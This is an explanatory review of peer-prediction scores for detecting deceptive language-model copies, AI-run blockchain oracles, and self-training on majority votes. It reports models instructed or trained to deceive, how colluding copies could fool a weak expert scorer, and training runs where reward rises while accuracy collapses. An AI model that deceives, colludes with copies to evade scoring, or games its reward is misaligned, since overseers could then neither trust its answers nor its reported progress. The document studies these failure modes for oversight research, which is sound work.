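Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. Even in an equilibrium, several participants could gain by changing their answers together. The first theorem's comparison with other equilibria covers only participants that each alter their own answer, not those that also use an easy-to-obtain signal, such as a pattern in the question's wording.

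### Training with a weak expert

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four clones of the original model answer questions and instructed one of them to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of their size. The researchers used the scores to sort the answers into 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and used further training to make the fine-tuned model favour the high-scoring ones.

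The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost and did better than models trained on direct ratings by SmolLM-135M or by the much larger Mistral-7B. The questions came from a collection of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not learned to deceive, so the method seems to have restored answers the deceptive model could already give rather than taught it new ones. Three of the four clones were honest, so deceptive clones were always a minority in the groups that produced the training pairs.

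### Why a weaker expert can work better

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants in each test were copies of a model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The scores worked better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. Direct ratings by a judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

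Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the source. Suppose the expert and the source are copies of a model that gives one answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Their answers match 82% of the time, and if the expert can't tell which answer is more common, the average score is 0.22. If the expert knows the more common answer, the average score is zero, because separate samples are independent once the question is fixed, so the source's answer adds nothing. The score thus depends on the expert's uncertainty about the model, which can differ from its uncertainty about the world.

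A strong expert can reward two participants more for sharing a wrong answer than for sharing the right one. If the expert initially gives the right answer a 90% chance, two participants who both report it can score at most ln(1/0.9) = 0.11. Two who both report the wrong answer can score up to ln(1/0.1) = 2.3, because the expert gave that answer only a 10% chance.

This may explain the pattern in the following table, which shows how each method's scores correlated with correctness. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

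| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, answers with higher scores were wrong more often. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to look small even when a method works well, but that can't explain why the correlation changes sign.

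Size is one factor among others. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert scored the honest copy higher on 81% of questions when the copies had 1.5 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert did so on 44% of questions when the copies had 7 billion.

A perfectly consistent expert would always give two participants the same score, because the score equals $\log\frac{\Pr(A_s,A_t)}{\Pr(A_s)\Pr(A_t)}$, which doesn't change when source and target swap places. The theory therefore can't explain the honest copy's higher score, which must come from something else, such as inconsistencies in a real expert's predictions.

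### Honest mistakes and coordinated deception

In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, but most people answer 3. The people who set the question for the 1982 SAT, a US college admissions test, also got it wrong.

Suppose every copy of a model believes the answer is 3. Each copy reports 3, and each report helps an expert that doesn't know the answer predict the other reports. Every copy is honest, because the theorems define honesty as reporting one's personal answer, whether or not it is true. By that definition, a copy that believed 3 but reported 4 would be dishonest.

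Coordinated deception differs from an honest shared mistake because the copies believe one thing and all report another. The theorems are about giving participants a reason to report what they believe, and a better payment rule might make coordinated lying unprofitable. No such rule can correct an honest shared mistake, because none of the copies has the right answer to report.

The score can't distinguish the two cases from each other, or from shared knowledge, because mutual information measures only how much one report reveals about another. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a related score, in which a model judges whether two texts derive from the same source. It acknowledges that resistance to manipulation may no longer go with quality if participants add unhelpful overlap. Copies of one model can produce such overlap unintentionally, through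 shared habits of phrasing and argument. Showing the expert the target's earlier answers probably removes some of this effect, since the expert can learn the target's style before it sees the source's answer.

The score tracks accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using Mistral-7B as the expert.

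| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The correlation was 0.66 across all science and technical subjects and 0.33 across the others. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors differ less on technical subjects. It may also matter that wrong answers to calculations tend to vary, while misconceptions about everyday facts are often shared. Mistral may also have been able to answer many of the general-knowledge questions already, so correct reports added little information. There are 255 data points, one for each model in each of the 85 subjects. The figures for single subjects use only some of them, so they are less certain than the two broad averages.

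Other methods that work without labels also pick up the wrong regularities. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several on statements by politicians and public figures, each labeled separately for truth and political leaning. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when prompted for factual correctness. Combining several predictors helped only partly. These methods look for regularities within one model rather than between reporters, but copies of the model would presumably share the same prominent features.

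### Several deceptive copies

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four Llama-3.1-8B copies, instructing one, two or three of them to give false but convincing answers. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored higher when they made up at least half of the group.

With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest copies still scored higher when one or two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also tested switching one copy between honesty and deception while keeping the other answers the same. Honesty scored higher overall in all three groups.

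This is encouraging, but the theory gives little reason to expect it when most of the group is deceptive. The deceptive copies also had no chance to coordinate. Each made up its own false answer, although copies with the same instructions may often have made up the same one. If they had agreed on a lie beforehand, they would have matched more often and probably scored higher. The models that the weak expert resisted were also not trying to raise their scores. Training them on the score would push them to find the expert's weaknesses.

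### The reply from mixed model families

Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method only measures how closely an answer resembles those of an honest majority. They used one honest and one deceptive version of each of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, so half the participants were deceptive. The scores still separated the two groups, and weaker experts again did better. They found the same trend with MisleadLM, which had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback rather than an instruction to lie.

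These tests are good evidence that the method doesn't need an honest majority or participants from the same model family. Copies are still a problem, since two deceptive Llama copies out of four were enough for deception to score higher than honesty when Mistral-7B was the expert. The tests also don't address honest mistakes, because they compared models instructed or trained to mislead with models that were not.

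The researchers' main defence against collusion is a large and diverse group. The slides include this defence among measures that are "more like heuristics than robust solutions", and list protection against collusion as future work. According to the slides, a participant has no incentive to report something that only it knows, because the information doesn't help predict anyone else. A large and diverse group reduces the chance that only one participant knows something, but a thousand copies of one model would not.

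### Other ways to score models against each other

Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted, to train models against sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion. For each question they drew 64 samples from one model, each with an answer and a prediction of how often the samples would answer "true". Training reduced the share of SmolLM3-3B's answers that changed under pressure from the user from 23% to 4%, and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Without pressure, accuracy stayed the same or fell by two points, depending on the prompt. As in the Llama experiment, the training appears to have brought out beliefs already encoded in the model.

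This rule gives no reward for unanimity that everyone predicts, but it can reward answers that move the samples toward unanimity. If 95% of samples answer "true" and the typical prediction is 80%, each "true" answer scores ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17. In two of the 26 training runs, one of which left out the reward for accurate predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly every question. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that samples can't raise their average score for answers by agreeing on an answering rule, though they would score the same if they all answered the opposite of what they believe. They also warn that the reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

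Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, score AI judges with determinants. For two judges who mark answers right or wrong, a two-by-two table counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Its determinant is the product of the two counts where the judges agree minus the product of the two where they disagree. The reward is the product of the determinants from two separate sets of tasks, so a judge that gives the same verdict on every task earns zero. If the table uses shares instead of counts, the independent participants from the earlier example would have a determinant of 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. Two copies that always match would have 0.25 and earn nearly eight times the reward. Chen and colleagues build their judges from different base models, which makes perfect matching less likely.

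Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, also mix model families. Small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. A score like Qiu and colleagues' measures how much each earlier answer helps predict the reference, and determines how strongly each model trains on its own answer. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. Two Llama models of different sizes also improved when they trained together, so different families may not be necessary. But agreement tends to be good evidence in mathematics, and the study did not test identical copies.

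Some tasks call for rankings instead of single answers. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose paying each reporter according to how many pairs of items it ranks in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. They prove that, under a broad class of models of how rankings vary, a reporter whose peers rank honestly does best by ranking honestly too. Two copies that always produced the same ranking would receive the highest possible payment, whatever the ranking's quality.

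*PROVE* (2026) studies coordinated approval between two agents that run the same model and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log, and a program checks that at least 99% of the log's 50-character segments appear in the messages. In some rounds the agents can't send the complete log, so if both accept, the study counts it as collusion. The program can check whether an agent received the log, but not whether two copies of one model would overlook the same error in it.

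## Schelling-point oracles run by AI validators

Peer-prediction rules try not to reward agreement that reporters could reach without looking at the evidence, but blockchain oracles mostly reward agreement however reporters reach it. An *oracle* brings outside facts to a blockchain, and a *Schelling-point oracle* does so by rewarding reporters who match the majority or median report.

Blockchains need oracles because they run *smart contracts*, programs that pay out money automatically when a condition is met. Many computers run each contract separately and have to get the same result. They can all check a sum or a digital signature, but if each of them looked up a price on the web, they might see different prices and disagree about who owns what. In *SchellingCoin*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, pointed out that no calculation can reveal the temperature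 in Berlin. He wanted contracts that protect businesses against swings in a cryptocurrency's price, and such contracts need the currency's price in dollars.

### How SchellingCoin works

SchellingCoin collects the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, in three steps:

1. Each reporter combines the price with their own address on the blockchain and publishes a *hash* of the two, a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can directly turn back into it.
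2. In the next block of transactions, the reporters publish the prices themselves. The system recomputes the hashes and discards any price that doesn't fit its code.
3. The system sorts the remaining prices and pays a fixed reward to everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The median becomes the official price.

If eight people report 1,900, 1,990, 1,998, 2,000, 2,000, 2,001, 2,020 and 2,600 dollars, the middle four earn the reward and the official price is 2,000. The sealed first step is meant to stop reporters from copying one another. In this simple form it hides little, because anyone can hash every plausible price with a reporter's address and see which result matches the reporter's code. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents this.

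For a yes-or-no question, the system can reward everyone who votes with the majority. With a reward of $P$, the payoffs are as follows.

| | You report the truth | You report the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Most others report the truth | $P$ | 0 |
| Most others report the falsehood | 0 | $P$ |

Telling the truth and telling a shared falsehood are both equilibria, since no voter gains by being the only one to deviate. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, adds penalties to this game, so that each voter gains or loses a fixed fraction of their balance. It argues that on objective questions, people who try to guess one another's votes will end up at the truth. But the payoffs don't favour the truth, and the penalties strengthen the incentive to match the majority equally whether the majority is right or wrong.

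Buterin expected the truth to win because he thought it was the easiest answer to coordinate on. Detectives question suspects in separate rooms because truthful accounts will match, while liars would have to agree on the same lie. This argument assumes that reporters who can't talk to each other have no other way to arrive at the same false answer. Copies of a language model can arrive at one without talking, as the coordination games between models showed.

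### The bribe that costs nothing

Buterin knew in 2014 that a tiny bribe could, in theory, make a false answer more attractive than the truth, but he thought the idea absurd in practice. He took a stronger version, which he credited to Andrew Miller, more seriously in *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015). In this version, the attacker promises to pay $P+\epsilon$, slightly more than the normal reward, to everyone who reports the falsehood, but only if the truth wins.

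| | You report the truth | You report the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Most others report the truth | $P$ | $P+\epsilon$ |
| Most others report the falsehood | 0 | $P$ |

Reporting the falsehood now pays more, whatever the other reporters do. If all reporters follow their own interest, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker only has to prove that the money exists, for instance by locking it in a smart contract. With 100 reporters, a reward of $10 and an extra $1, at most 49 people could claim the $11 bribe, so $539 is enough.

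Buterin's preferred fix, based on an idea of Paul Sztorc's, makes reporters put down a large deposit that the minority loses when the vote is close. With a $1,000 deposit, the attacker has to lock up nearly $50,000. The attack still works, but fewer people can afford it. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) makes the more basic objection that Schelling's focal points apply to people who can't communicate fully or make binding deals, whereas blockchain users can chat on Reddit and write contracts with one another. It also objects that these systems pay reporters for joining the majority whether or not the majority is truthful.

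An attacker can bribe many reporters to give the same false answer, but doesn't need to if they all run a model that already tends to give it.

### UMA and the Strategy dispute

Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, uses an oracle called UMA that holds a vote only when someone objects. A proposer posts an answer with a bond, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it in time. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that users had disputed 558 of about 140,000 Polymarket markets by October 2025. The Defiant (2026) reports more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

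After a second challenge, holders of UMA's token vote on the question. DL News explains that the votes stay secret until polling ends and that voters in the minority pay a penalty, so this is SchellingCoin's game with one vote per token.

In June 2026, a UMA vote settled a dispute over a Polymarket market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. On June 1, the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. Polymarket clarified in a note the same day that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power then went to "No".

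Traders who had bet on "Yes" were furious, since the sale had taken place in time. Under the new note, "No" was a defensible reading of the rules. But a voter who cared only about matching the others would also have chosen it, because everyone could tell from the note which answer to expect. The 98.6% is therefore poor evidence that the voters judged the question independently.

The human voters may not have been very independent. The Defiant cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about a fifth of disputes at least one voter had bet on the result. Language models are appealing as replacements largely because they have no bets to protect.

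### GenLayer's validators

GenLayer uses language models in place of the human voters. As in the bet on the mayoral race, one of five validators acts as leader and proposes an answer, which the other four check with their own models. According to GenLayer, the network picks the five at random, and the four only need to get an answer equivalent to the leader's, not an identically worded one. The contract's developer defines equivalence. For example, two reports of a hurricane might count as equivalent if they roughly agree on its category and location. If a majority doesn't support the leader's answer, the network appoints a new leader and starts again.

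Anyone who appeals has to post a bond. More validators then vote on the existing result. If they overturn it, the network doubles the set of validators and a new leader proposes an answer. This can go on until every validator takes part.

GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* repeats the jury theorem's condition that the judges must be independent. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025), an essay from inside the project, argues that random seeds keep the votes independent even if all the operators choose the same model. A *seed* is the number a computer uses to generate its random draws. Two validators with different seeds draw their answers separately, like two rolls of the same loaded die.

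### Testing the random-seed argument

The essay is right about any single question, since Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between samples once the question was fixed. But the model's bias towards one answer remains, and drawing more samples only makes that answer more certain to be the most common.

The table shows how often a majority of validators gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question if they all run the same model with independent seeds. The committee size roughly doubles at each step, as it might after successive appeals.

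| Validators | Model errs in 10% of samples | Model errs in 70% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 92.2% |
| 23 | under 0.001% | 97.9% |
| 47 | under 0.001% | 99.8% |

Appeals work well on the easier question, where the first committee reaches a wrong verdict only through bad luck. On the harder question, they make a wrong verdict almost certain. The rule for replacing leaders also makes errors more likely. If a leader proposes the right answer to the harder question, the other four validators reject it 65% of the time, and the next leader will probably propose the wrong one. With these restarts included, and assuming fresh samples each time, five validators accept the wrong answer about 86% of the time.

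The essay doesn't claim that the majority will be right. In its version of the jury theorem, $p$ is the probability that a validator votes with the eventual majority of a very large group, and the theorem says only that committees converge on that majority's view. For copies of one model and a question with two answers, the condition $p > 0.5$ then says almost nothing. The eventual majority is whichever answer the model gives more than half the time, so the condition holds for every question except an exact tie, including all the questions the model usually gets wrong. The condition becomes demanding only when some validators are malicious. If a share $\alpha$ of them is, the essay requires

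$$p \ge \frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

which is 0.714 when 30% are malicious. A model with a strong preference for a wrong answer meets this requirement more easily than one that is undecided.

Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets three times each, using only information from before UMA's decision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all three times on 248 markets, and its majority answer differed from UMA's ruling on 31 of the 259. At least 20 of those disagreements recurred in every run, because its answers varied on only 11 markets. If three reporters each had a 12% chance of disagreeing with UMA on every market, independently of one another, all three would on average disagree with it on fewer than one of the 259.

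UMA's ruling can be wrong, and Claude may have been right in some of the 20 cases. Either way, rerunning Claude with new seeds would not have changed its answer. For Qwen Max, the same calculation gives at least 18 recurring disagreements out of 28. GPT-4o was much less stable, and its figures don't show whether any of its 56 disagreements recurred in all three runs.

### Incentives to run the popular model

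The essay treats systematic bias as separate from independence, and concedes that validators that share a model may independently converge on a biased answer. It suggests giving them different roles, so that one reads the evidence as a sceptical lawyer and another as an investigative journalist, but does not measure how much this helps.

The essay also argues that when votes are sealed and fees make it costly to stay silent, validators can coordinate only on the truth. Sealing prevents a validator from copying another's vote, but not from running the same model. Suppose a popular model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a better one on 95%, that their errors are independent, and that each model always gives the same answer to the same question. If the other four validators run the popular model, an operator who runs it too matches them every time. An operator with the better model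 matches them on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of questions and is in the minority on the other 14%. If the network penalises dissenters, as the essay says it does, letting operators choose their own models will tend to reduce the variety of models in use.

On other pages, GenLayer assumes that its validators use different models, and on one it says that it connects each validator to a "unique" language model. But it has also paid for model access on its test network and promised every test validator free credits from one provider, Aleph Cloud. The validators may still have chosen different models, since one provider may offer many, but free access probably narrows the range.

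There appear to be no public figures on which models the validators run or how often the network rules wrongly. GenLayer was still in testing when Stakely (2026), a company that runs validators, described the launch of GenLayer's Bradbury test network in March. GenLayer's questions for Bradbury included which model is best for each contract and how honest, lazy and malicious validators are treated. If one model turns out to be best for a type of contract, publishing that result would give every operator a reason to switch to it.

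### How well models settle real markets

A test outside GenLayer gives some idea of how accurate such validators might be. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) describes how Chainlink, a large oracle provider, tested an AI system on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. The system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected web pages and had GPT-4o decide what had happened. It was right 89.3% of the time overall, 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. It had trouble ordering events and counting them over time, for example when asked whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

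By comparison, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the accuracy of people's answers to UMA's oracle at 98.2%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better. Chainlink chose markets with more than $100,000 in bets, which news sites tend to cover well, so the test questions may have been easier than average.

Chainlink tested only one model. Vass and colleagues suggest that several models with different sources could improve reliability, but they doubt that consensus alone can remove biases that come from training data the models increasingly share.

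A panel test a year later supports the doubt. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, to DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model named as GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. Each model was right on 81% to 82% of the questions. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 91%. The actual majority was right on 82.9%, which is only six more questions than the best single model got right.

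The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. All three models were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent. These 114 questions account for more than half of the majority vote's 203 errors, and no way of weighting the votes could have corrected them.

Some of this overlap comes from the evidence rather than the models, because Kota gave all three the same search results. Asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, all three models wrongly answered no, and none of their ten sources mentioned him. Another question asked about cuts to Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. All three models worked out from the sources that the cuts would probably pass the $800 billion threshold, but they answered no because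 no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Kalshi had settled the question as yes. Separate searches could help with the first kind of error but probably not with the second. A hackathon project that Chainlink lists would let models from four companies cast UMA votes, but it also gives them all identical context.

Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and vote again. Accuracy was only 76%, which Kota blames on confident models talking others out of correct answers. The figures don't support this explanation, because most of the drop in accuracy happened before the debate began. Only 88 answers changed during the debate, for a net loss of two correct answers out of more than 3,500. Where the models agreed before any discussion, they were right 80% of the time in this experiment and 88% in the other, although the procedure up to that point was supposed to be identical.

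Agreement was still useful for deciding which questions to leave to people. Unanimous answers with above-median confidence were right 97.9% of the time and covered 47% of the questions. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time.

AI already plays a limited part in settling Polymarket's bets. Morgan, in *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%*, reported in March 2026 that a UMA bot proposes answers, which people can still dispute. Kota gives the bot's overall accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another, with up to 95% on clear-cut events. The bot also compares each answer with the market's current price. The price is easy to obtain, but if most traders have misread the rules, this check will favour their mistake. UMA's design has the advantage that one person who spots the error can stop the proposal from becoming final, whereas an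 AI panel needs a majority to spot it.

### One fixed model with a high bar for overturning it

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes to keep UMA's two stages but have a language model make the first report. Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised machine-learning systems, would fix the model and prompt before betting opens, so that bets could not influence the answer. Token holders could still overturn the report, but only with a large majority.

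Let $\epsilon$ be the model's error rate and $\alpha$ the share of votes needed to overturn its report. If the report is right, an attacker needs a share $\alpha$ of the votes to replace it. If it is wrong, the attacker only has to keep honest voters from correcting it, and a share of $1-\alpha$ is enough. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as

$$\delta = \max\{(1-\epsilon)(1-\alpha),\ \epsilon\alpha\}$$

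which is lowest when $\alpha = 1-\epsilon$. A model that errs 5% of the time calls for a 95% majority and has a vulnerability of 0.0475. If bettors can influence the first report, as Gensyn says they can at UMA, the best possible guarantee is 0.5.

This protection also makes wrong reports very hard to correct. Anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can block a correction, and even honest voters may not reach 95% agreement. In an earlier Polymarket dispute about whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, the winning answer got about 93% of the vote, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. That would be too little to overturn a report under Gensyn's rule.

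The formula also uses an average error rate, but an attacker can look for questions on which the model does much worse. If the model has a 70% chance of error on a particular question and the threshold stays at 95%, the vulnerability is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, which is worse than the 0.5 that Gensyn wants to improve on. Publishing the model and prompt makes such questions easier to find, although the attacker still has to guess what evidence the model will see when the market closes. Gensyn acknowledges that language models' errors are concentrated in ways that make a planned attack cheap, and suggests auditing the model on past questions and rewarding people who find biases. The investment firm a16z crypto has published a similar proposal, in which one model settles a market and both the model and the prompt are fixed at the start. Both proposals protect against bettors' influence by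 relying entirely on one model, at least for the first report.

### Discounting validators that behave alike

A proposal from August 2026 goes the other way and reduces the voting power of validators that resemble the rest. Yusuf (2026), in *Coordination Collapse and the Optimality of Silence*, gives validator $j$, who holds a share $s_j$ of the stake, the weight

$$w_j = \frac{s_j d_j}{\sum_i s_i d_i}, \qquad d_j = 1-\text{corr}(M_j,\bar M)$$

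where $M_j$ is a list of numbers that describe the validator's recent behaviour and $\bar M$ is the average list for all validators. Yusuf applied it to the computers that maintain Ethereum, using features such as the timing of their messages. The formula is meant to shrink the influence of a few large operators that act alike. The published weights don't quite follow from it, however. By the formula, small independent validators should have 3.4 times the weight of Lido, the largest operator, but the table gives them 6.9 times.

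The formula compares each validator with the average, not with other individual validators. A small group that runs the same unusual model and always makes the same unusual mistakes could therefore keep most of its weight.

Yusuf raises a more serious objection, that honest validators also behave alike. The effect can be extreme if behaviour is measured by answers to factual questions. Suppose ten validators with equal stakes answer yes-or-no questions, and yes and no are equally often correct. Nine of them are independently right 95% of the time, and the tenth tosses a coin. Each accurate validator has a correlation of 0.90 with the average, because they all tend to give the correct answer, so its $d$ is about 0.10. The coin-tosser's correlation is 0.12, so its $d$ is 0.88. After the weighting, the coin-tosser holds 51% of the votes and decides every question alone.

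Yusuf provisionally proposes subtracting what honest validators have in common and measuring the correlation in what remains. This would be straightforward if the correct answers were available, because the oracle could correlate errors instead of votes, but they aren't available when it needs to weigh the votes. If the oracle uses the majority's answer instead, a mistake that most validators share will count as honest agreement, and the validators who got the question right will appear wrong.

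## Training a model to agree with its own majority

A Schelling-point oracle can influence which model a validator runs, but its payments don't change the model. In test-time reinforcement learning, the same kind of payment does. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times and adjusts it so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing each answer with an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with the model's own majority vote:

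1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Of the 64 solutions, 32 go into training. Each earns 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model votes on the next questions, and later on the same ones again.

A yes-or-no oracle also pays reporters who match the majority. In this kind of training, though, all the votes are samples from one model, and rewarding an answer makes the model more likely to give it in the next vote.

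### Two questions followed through training

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions. On question A, 60% of its samples are right. On question B, 60% are wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the majority answer's new probability $p'$ if training on one vote runs to completion:

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

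Here $p$ is the old probability and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table assumes that the odds double each round and that each vote uses enough samples for the more common answer to win every time.

| Round | A: samples right | B: samples right | Average accuracy | Average reward |
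|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 50% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.999 |

The reward approaches its maximum while accuracy stays at 50%. If eight in ten questions were like A, accuracy would rise from 56% to 80%, the score a majority vote of the original model would have got. So when training treats each question separately, the method teaches the model to always give the answer it originally gave most often.

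With few samples, chance can change the outcome of a vote. A vote of eight samples on question A goes to the wrong answer 29% of the time, if ties are broken at random, compared with about 5% for 64 samples. In the example, one wrong vote would cut the right answer's share from 60% to 43% and make the wrong answer more likely. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, found that on multiple-choice questions, early sampling noise determines which answer wins when two start close together. They continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps. On 1,792 of those questions, one answer reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer overtook it afterwards.

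### What the method achieved

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a test's questions, without the answers, and then scored it on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of single samples that were correct before and after training. AMC is a US mathematics competition easier than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
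| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA, where each question has only four options, so wrong answers are more likely to match. Training on one test also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others.

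Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right on 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, so something other than difficulty must have lowered its score on the easiest ones. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or word fragments), with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were right. The model may largely have learned to stop and state an answer.

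Zuo and colleagues also explain why training can work when the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's samples was right on only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because the correct rewards on a question can all be zeros. If 17% of samples give the wrong majority answer, 5% give the right answer and the rest are scattered, then 78% of the rewards are correct, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

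### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*) used nearly the same method on a much larger set of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mathematics problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 samples per problem. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems not used in training.

At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers, and roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, about halfway through the first pass over the problems, and then fell, while training with true answers kept improving the model. The reward jumped as accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

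By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every question. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote "espionage" and then put a 1 in the final-answer box. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. On 12,000 easier problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first did as well as it did when training on true answers, but it collapsed after more than two passes through them.

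He et al. tried to prevent collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base by tuning the training settings, but even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps. The number of training problems mattered more. In 600-step runs, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell.

### Why every question gets the same answer

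Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving every question the same answer. It can also do so by giving each question its own fixed answer, as in the example with questions A and B, so the size of the reward doesn't explain why the model ends up answering 1 to every question.

Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that questions share. Suppose three samples vote on a yes-or-no question, and "yes" has probability $p$. The average push towards "yes" is proportional to

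$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

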